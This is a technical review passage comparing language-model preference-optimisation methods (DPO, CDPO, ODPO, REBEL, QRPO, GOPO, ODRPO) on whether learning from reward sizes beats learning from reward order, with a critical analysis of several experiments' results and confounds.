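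### Ordered rewards in sequential problems

Researchers faced a similar problem in sequential decision-making before language models became the main application. If rewards have an order but no sizes, a learner can't add them up along a trajectory. In 2011, Weng defined a Markov decision process with ordinal rewards, in which each step yields one of several reward tiers, ranked from worst to best. The learner can count how often each tier occurs, but it needs a rule for comparing these counts.

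One rule is a quantile criterion, which Gilbert and Weng proposed for reinforcement learning in 2016. It judges a policy by a chosen point in its distribution of outcomes, such as the median. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and kills 40%, while a second cures 30% and leaves the rest unchanged. The first treatment's median outcome is a cure and the second's is no change, so a learner that maximises the median chooses the first. A learner that maximises the tenth percentile chooses the second, because the first's tenth percentile is death. The designer therefore chooses a quantile in place of the missing reward sizes.

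*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper by Zap and colleagues, uses the chance that one action yields a better tier than another. Its version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, works as follows:

1. For each state s and action a, keep a list D(s,a) of how often the learner expects each tier to follow, with later rewards discounted by γ.
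2. Divide the list by its total to turn it into probabilities.
3. For every pair of actions in the state, calculate the chance that a tier drawn from the first is better than one drawn from the second, counting a tie as half.
4. Give each action the average of its chances against all the others, and usually choose the action with the highest average.
5. After receiving a tier and reaching state s′, move D(s,a) part of the way towards the new tier's count plus γ times the list for the best action in s′.

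In the deep version, a separate neural network for each action predicts the list. This rule doesn't solve the medical problem that partly motivated the method. In the example above, it would choose the first treatment, because that treatment gives the better outcome 51% of the time. Counting wins doesn't distinguish a death from a missed cure. A designer would have to add a separate rule against the lowest tier to exclude the first treatment, which Zap and colleagues note is possible.

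An action's value also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose one action always yields tier 2, and a second yields tier 3 with probability 0.55 and tier 1 otherwise. The second action beats the first 55% of the time, so the learner chooses it. If we add a third action that always yields tier 1, and count a tie as half a win, the first action's average score against the other two is 0.73 and the second's is 0.66, so the learner switches to the first. The third action never beats either of the others, but it changes the set of actions they are compared with.

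Zap and colleagues tested the method on two benchmark control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot). They compared it with standard learners that received either the original rewards or rewards rescaled by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100. On CartPole, ordinal Q-learning reached the maximum score sooner than standard Q-learning. On Acrobot, standard Q-learning with the original rewards improved faster, but the two were about equal after 10,000 episodes. With neural networks and 1,000 episodes, the ordinal learner and the standard learner with the original rewards both solved Acrobot almost every time, while the standard learner with rescaled rewards solved it only 60% of the time. Ordinal Q-learning took about twice as long to run as standard Q-learning on CartPole and 1.5 times as long on Acrobot.

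These results show that an ordinal learner can cope with badly scaled rewards, but they give little evidence of how much is lost when a learner ignores the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Acrobot has only two rewards, one for each step before the goal and one for reaching it, so there is only one gap. The rescaling also removed the penalty for each step, and removing it can change the best policy when episodes vary in length.

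## Experiments that give the same reward in different forms

An experimenter can measure how much the sizes of reward gaps help by training two models on rewards from the same source, one with the sizes and one with only the order, and comparing them. Experiments like this on language models seem to disagree. Whitfill and Slocum got better models when they used the sizes, as did Amini and colleagues, but Choi and colleagues got better models when they discarded them.

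### Amounts that people state

Whitfill and Slocum had labellers price answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic had published. The labellers were undergraduates and freelancers, who earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with one another. For each pair of answers, they put the better one first and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In part of the dataset, they used the value of one reference improvement as the unit instead of money. By their own rough estimate, this took 6–10% longer than picking a winner.

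A dollar can mean more to one labeller than to another, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Agreement was only about 67% on a small set of pairs that more than one person judged. Each pair in the training data has a single labeller, so there is no second label to check for mistakes.

To check that the amounts were more than noise, the researchers trained one model on the amounts and another on the winners alone. They compared the reward gaps that each model implied with held-out amounts. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on amounts. Squared error also penalises gaps that have the right proportions but the wrong scale, so this figure may overstate how much better that model identified which pairs mattered.

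In the most direct test, which involved no network training, Whitfill and Slocum mixed two models that differed on only three prompts, with weights θ and 1 − θ. Labellers picked a winner and stated a payment for each prompt, and also said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum chose θ once with DPO, using the winners, and once with CDPO, their proposed method for amounts, which applies REBEL's squared error to the payments.

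With equal weights as the reference policy, the mixture implies the same reward gap on all three prompts, beta × log[θ/(1 − θ)]. The squared error is smallest when

beta × log[ θ/(1 − θ) ] = average of the three amounts

where an amount is positive if the first model's answer is better and negative if it is worse. CDPO therefore favours the model with the larger total, while DPO favours the one that wins on more prompts. The experiment comes down to whether a sum of stated amounts predicts someone's overall preference better than a majority vote does.

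In 401 trials, CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. These add up to 60 because either choice counted as right when the labeller liked both models equally, which must have happened 12 times. Excluding these ties, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO four times.

Two features of the experiment may have helped CDPO. Labellers who have just priced three differences may choose their overall preference by adding up the prices. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

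They then trained a real network, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on the human data. The table below counts a pair as correctly ordered if training raised the better answer's probability by a larger factor than the worse answer's. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
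| Held-out pairs in the right order | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This pattern would be expected if CDPO prioritised the pairs that mattered most and did worse on style as a result. But random guessing would order half the pairs correctly, so neither model had learned much about the preferences in the data. The style figures exactly match six and five pairs out of nine, so they may rest on very few examples. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more often than DPO, but the gain was only 2.1 percentage points, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error.

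The results also depend heavily on beta, which was 0.1 in the table. With beta at 0.01, CDPO ordered 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With beta at 0.25, both got 34%. A model that had learned nothing should get about 50%, so 34% suggests a very small test set or a problem with the training or the measurement. The two methods were about equal on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### When the scorer is also the judge

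Whitfill and Slocum also ran a simulation that replaced people with a reward model they had fine-tuned on the human amounts. The reward model scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. CDPO learned from the difference between the two scores, while DPO learned only from the sign of that difference. The same reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. CDPO's average improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's.

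CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many, though their step counts support a seventh rather than a tenth. On held-out pairs, the two methods did about equally well when the scores were close, and CDPO's advantage increased as the gap between the scores grew.

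The sizes of the scores in this simulation are correct by construction, and the final test averages those same scores, whose sizes DPO never received. The simulation shows that CDPO can use the extra information, but not that a real source of scores would provide it.

Amini and colleagues had used a similar design a year earlier to test ODPO, the version of DPO with an offset for the score difference. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier picked the winner in each pair, set ODPO's offset and judged the results. Amini and colleagues trained each method with 14 values of beta and plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the starting model. Of the runs that no other run beat on both measures, ODPO produced all of those with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs and 66% of those with 7,500. ODPO's higher rewards therefore did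 not come only from moving further from the starting model.

In Amini and colleagues' experiments, the size of the score difference was useful, but ODPO worked better when the offset used the logarithm of that difference instead of the plain difference. It reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 with the logarithm, but needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward with the plain difference.

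ODPO's advantage was much smaller in the summarisation test, where the score differences came from people's ratings on a seven-point scale and GPT-4 picked the better summary. A win rate counts a large improvement the same as a small one, so it may not reflect all of ODPO's gain in average score.

### The same scores after careful tuning

Matrenok and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, training 225 models for each method. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and used the chat datasets Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. For each method they tried nine combinations of learning rate and beta in six data settings, such as training on the dataset's own answers or on new answers from the starting model. They chose the best model on validation data and repeated runs with three random seeds.

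All the scores came from one reward model, ArmoRM. QRPO and REBEL received its scores, while DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for length, learned only which answer in each pair scored higher. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
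| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

The comparison between REBEL and DPO is the most informative about whether the size of a reward difference is useful, because both methods learn from pairs but only REBEL uses the score difference. REBEL at best matched DPO and in one case was seven points behind. ArmoRM also scored the final models on test prompts. The two methods' length-corrected average scores were within 0.0015 of each other in all four cases, while training had raised the average by 0.012 to 0.039.

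CDPO has the same loss as a single round of REBEL, so this experiment nearly repeats the simulation in which using the sizes of reward differences gave a 50% larger improvement. Tuning is one likely reason for the different outcome. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the training target of REBEL or CDPO at a given beta, but it doesn't affect DPO, which uses only the ranking of the scores. Whitfill and Slocum used a single beta for both methods, and it may have suited CDPO better. The reward models and training data also differed, so tuning may not be the only reason.

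QRPO had the highest win rate, or shared it, in every row. It turns each score into a quantile before training. For Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues estimated that quantile from a single reference answer, so every reward was either 0 or 1. For UltraFeedback they used three reference answers, which allows four different rewards. QRPO's lead therefore can't come from the spacing of ArmoRM's scores. It may come from learning from each answer separately, which avoids training the model to prefer one good answer over another.

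The algorithm can matter as much as the information it is given. SimPO and DPO are given the same winners, but they differ by 7.6 points in the second row of the table.

### Length bias

Matrenok and colleagues found that training on the sizes of rewards may help keep models from favouring long answers. ArmoRM's developers had trained it not to favour length for its own sake. Llama models trained on Magpie-Air with DPO and SimPO still gave longer answers higher implied rewards, while those trained with REBEL and QRPO showed little sign of this. The SimPO models wrote shorter answers on average, but among those answers implied reward rose with length as strongly as it did for DPO.

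These results suggest that the bias towards length returns when scores are reduced to winners. Suppose that the longer of two answers scores 0.1 higher in nine pairs out of ten and 0.9 lower in the tenth. Length then makes no difference to the average score, but the longer answer wins 90% of the pairs. A learner trained only on winners would therefore learn to write longer answers, unlike one trained on the score differences.

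This could explain REBEL's result, but it explains QRPO's less well, because QRPO's rewards in that experiment were only 0 or 1. QRPO also did not always avoid long answers. When Matrenok and colleagues trained Llama on UltraFeedback, QRPO won 65.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval before correcting for length and 49.8% after.

### Programs scored by their tests

In the chat experiments, the scores are a learned model's estimates of what people like. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on LeetCode problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward, which requires no such estimate. They judged the results by the average share passed.

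| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

REBEL scored four points lower than DPO here, even though it learned from exact differences in pass rate and the final test was an average of pass rates. Learning from the sizes of reward differences therefore doesn't always help, even when the reward is the true objective.

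Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to the information that the other methods lose when they convert rewards to preferences. DPO and SimPO do lose information this way, but REBEL kept the reward differences and did worse than DPO. QRPO itself kept only each program's rank among the reference policy's programs. QRPO also led DPO by only 2.5 points, with reported spreads of 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO.

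These results come from one starting model and one dataset. REBEL's squared error and DPO's logistic loss also differ in more than the information they use, so the results don't show that the size of a difference in pass rate is useless. A cleaner test would keep REBEL's loss and replace every difference in pass rate with +1 or −1.

### Ranks in place of learned scores

Choi and colleagues made almost exactly this replacement in GRPO. Their method, GOPO, changes only the advantages, spacing them evenly by rank. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and to chat, sampling eight answers to each of 128 prompts at every step. The scores came from reward models trained mainly on comparisons.

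Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 compare GOPO's answers with GRPO's from the same point in training. GPT-5 judged each pair on five criteria, including correctness and verbosity, and the answer it preferred on most of them won. The table averages GOPO's win rates over all the reported training points and the three reported sampling temperatures.

| Model size | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 55% | 51% |
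| 4 billion | 53% | 53% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 53% |

Individual results range from 46% to 62%. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation score in about half as many steps. At that point, its answers won 50% to 53% of comparisons with those of the finished GRPO model. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions such as avoiding commas, the smallest model did better with GOPO and reached its best scores earlier.

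Choi and colleagues attribute GOPO's gains to unreliable spacing in the reward models' scores. But GOPO also achieved higher average scores than GRPO from the reward model it trained on, for both training prompts and new ones. If unreliable spacing were the main cause, GRPO should have raised those scores more, because it follows them more closely, and GOPO should have won only according to an independent judge.

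Larger updates would explain both results. As noted earlier, GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, typically by about 31% with eight answers per prompt, and Choi and colleagues give a single learning rate for both methods. How much this enlarges the updates depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, rescales its steps and would cancel much of a uniform increase. Larger advantages would still give the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which stays the same.

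The rule for ending training may also have helped GOPO. For the two larger models, Choi and colleagues stopped training when GOPO's policy reached a set KL divergence from the reference policy. GRPO's divergence grows more slowly, so it was lower than GOPO's at the same step. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 57% of the summary comparisons in the first third of training but only 50% in the last third, which suggests that GRPO may have caught up. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rate stayed at 57%, so faster learning may not explain its whole advantage. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, as Amini and colleagues did with ODPO and DPO, would help to settle this.

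### Grades from a noisy judge

Patel and colleagues trained two policy models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on grades from 1 to 10 that a language model gave directly, without a reward model fitted to comparisons. They compared ODRPO, which splits each grade into thresholds, with GRPO and with MaxRL, which divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. They averaged the results over three benchmarks.

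ODRPO raised that average in every case, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. The largest relative gain was on a test of whether answers stick to a given document, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% with MaxRL and 16.3% with ODRPO. Switching from MaxRL to ODRPO lowered the same model's score for following instructions from 66.1% to 64.4%. Patel and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores. They also say that the reward crashed partway through a GRPO run, so ODRPO's lead in that comparison may partly reflect one bad run.

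ODRPO keeps much of the spacing between grades, so its gains don't show that using the order of grades is better than using their size. Patel and colleagues attribute the gains to ODRPO's resistance to noise in the grades. In one of their experiments, they had the grader mark every answer up to 32 times and used the most common grade, which should remove much of the random noise. If ODRPO led because it resists noise, its lead should have shrunk.

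Grading each answer repeatedly did not close the gap between MaxRL and ODRPO. With one grade per answer, MaxRL won 53.2% of comparisons with the starting model and the best version of ODRPO won 57.2%. With repeated grading, MaxRL peaked at 54.6% and ODRPO reached 59.8%. Some grading errors remained, because repeated grading can't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time, but another cause of the gap seems likely.

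Update size is again a possible explanation. By the end of training the average grade was about 8, so MaxRL gave an answer one grade above average an advantage of only 1/8. ODRPO's final rescaling over the batch returns its advantages to a normal size. If MaxRL had no such rescaling, its updates would have been much weaker relative to the KL penalty.

### Why the results seem to conflict

A natural explanation is that reward sizes help when they are the true objective and do harm when they come from a reward model fitted to comparisons, because that model's scores are more reliable for the order of rewards than for the distances between them. The table compares this explanation with the results of each experiment that separates sizes from order reasonably well.

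| Comparison | Source of the sizes | What the test measures | Better results with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDPO and DPO, choice between two models | People's stated amounts | Overall preference | Sizes |
| CDPO and DPO, human data | People's stated amounts | Order of pairs, and wins | Sizes, by a little |
| CDPO and DPO, simulation | Reward model fine-tuned on amounts | Average score from the same model | Sizes |
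| ODPO and DPO, film reviews and toxicity | Classifier | Average score from the same classifier | Sizes |
| ODPO and DPO, summaries | People's ratings | Wins | Sizes, by a little |
| REBEL and DPO, chat | ArmoRM | Average score from ArmoRM, and wins | Neither, or order |
| REBEL and DPO, programs | Test suites | Average pass rate | Order |
| GRPO and GOPO | Reward models fitted to comparisons | Average score from the same model, and wins | Order |

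The explanation fits the experiments with CDPO and ODPO. The experiment on programs contradicts it, because the sizes were exactly the objective and the method that used them did worse. REBEL's chat results don't support it either. ArmoRM's developers trained it on absolute ratings, and its average score was one of the final tests, yet REBEL gained nothing from using the differences. The explanation also doesn't fully explain GOPO's results, because GOPO ignored the spacing of the reward model's scores and still got higher average scores from that model.

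Differences between the tests explain some of the pattern. A learner gains more on an average score by getting large gaps right, while a win rate counts narrow and overwhelming wins equally. This fits ODPO's lead, which was clear on average scores but doubtful on wins. It doesn't fit two other results: CDPO did better on Arena-Hard, which counts wins, and DPO did better on pass rates, which are averages.

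The results of Whitfill and Slocum conflict less with those of Choi and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies discard different information. Suppose eight answers to one prompt score from 1 to 8, and eight answers to another score from 5.01 to 5.08. CDPO's target gap between the best and worst answers would be 100 times larger for the first prompt than for the second. GRPO and GOPO would treat the two prompts alike, because both methods give every group's advantages the same overall spread.

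GRPO therefore discards the information about which prompts matter most, and GOPO additionally discards only the uneven spacing between rewards within a group. Whitfill and Slocum's case for stated amounts rests mainly on trade-offs between prompts, which a comparison of GOPO with GRPO can't test. RLOO keeps the scale of reward differences across prompts, so comparing GOPO with RLOO at equal KL divergence would match their experiments more closely.
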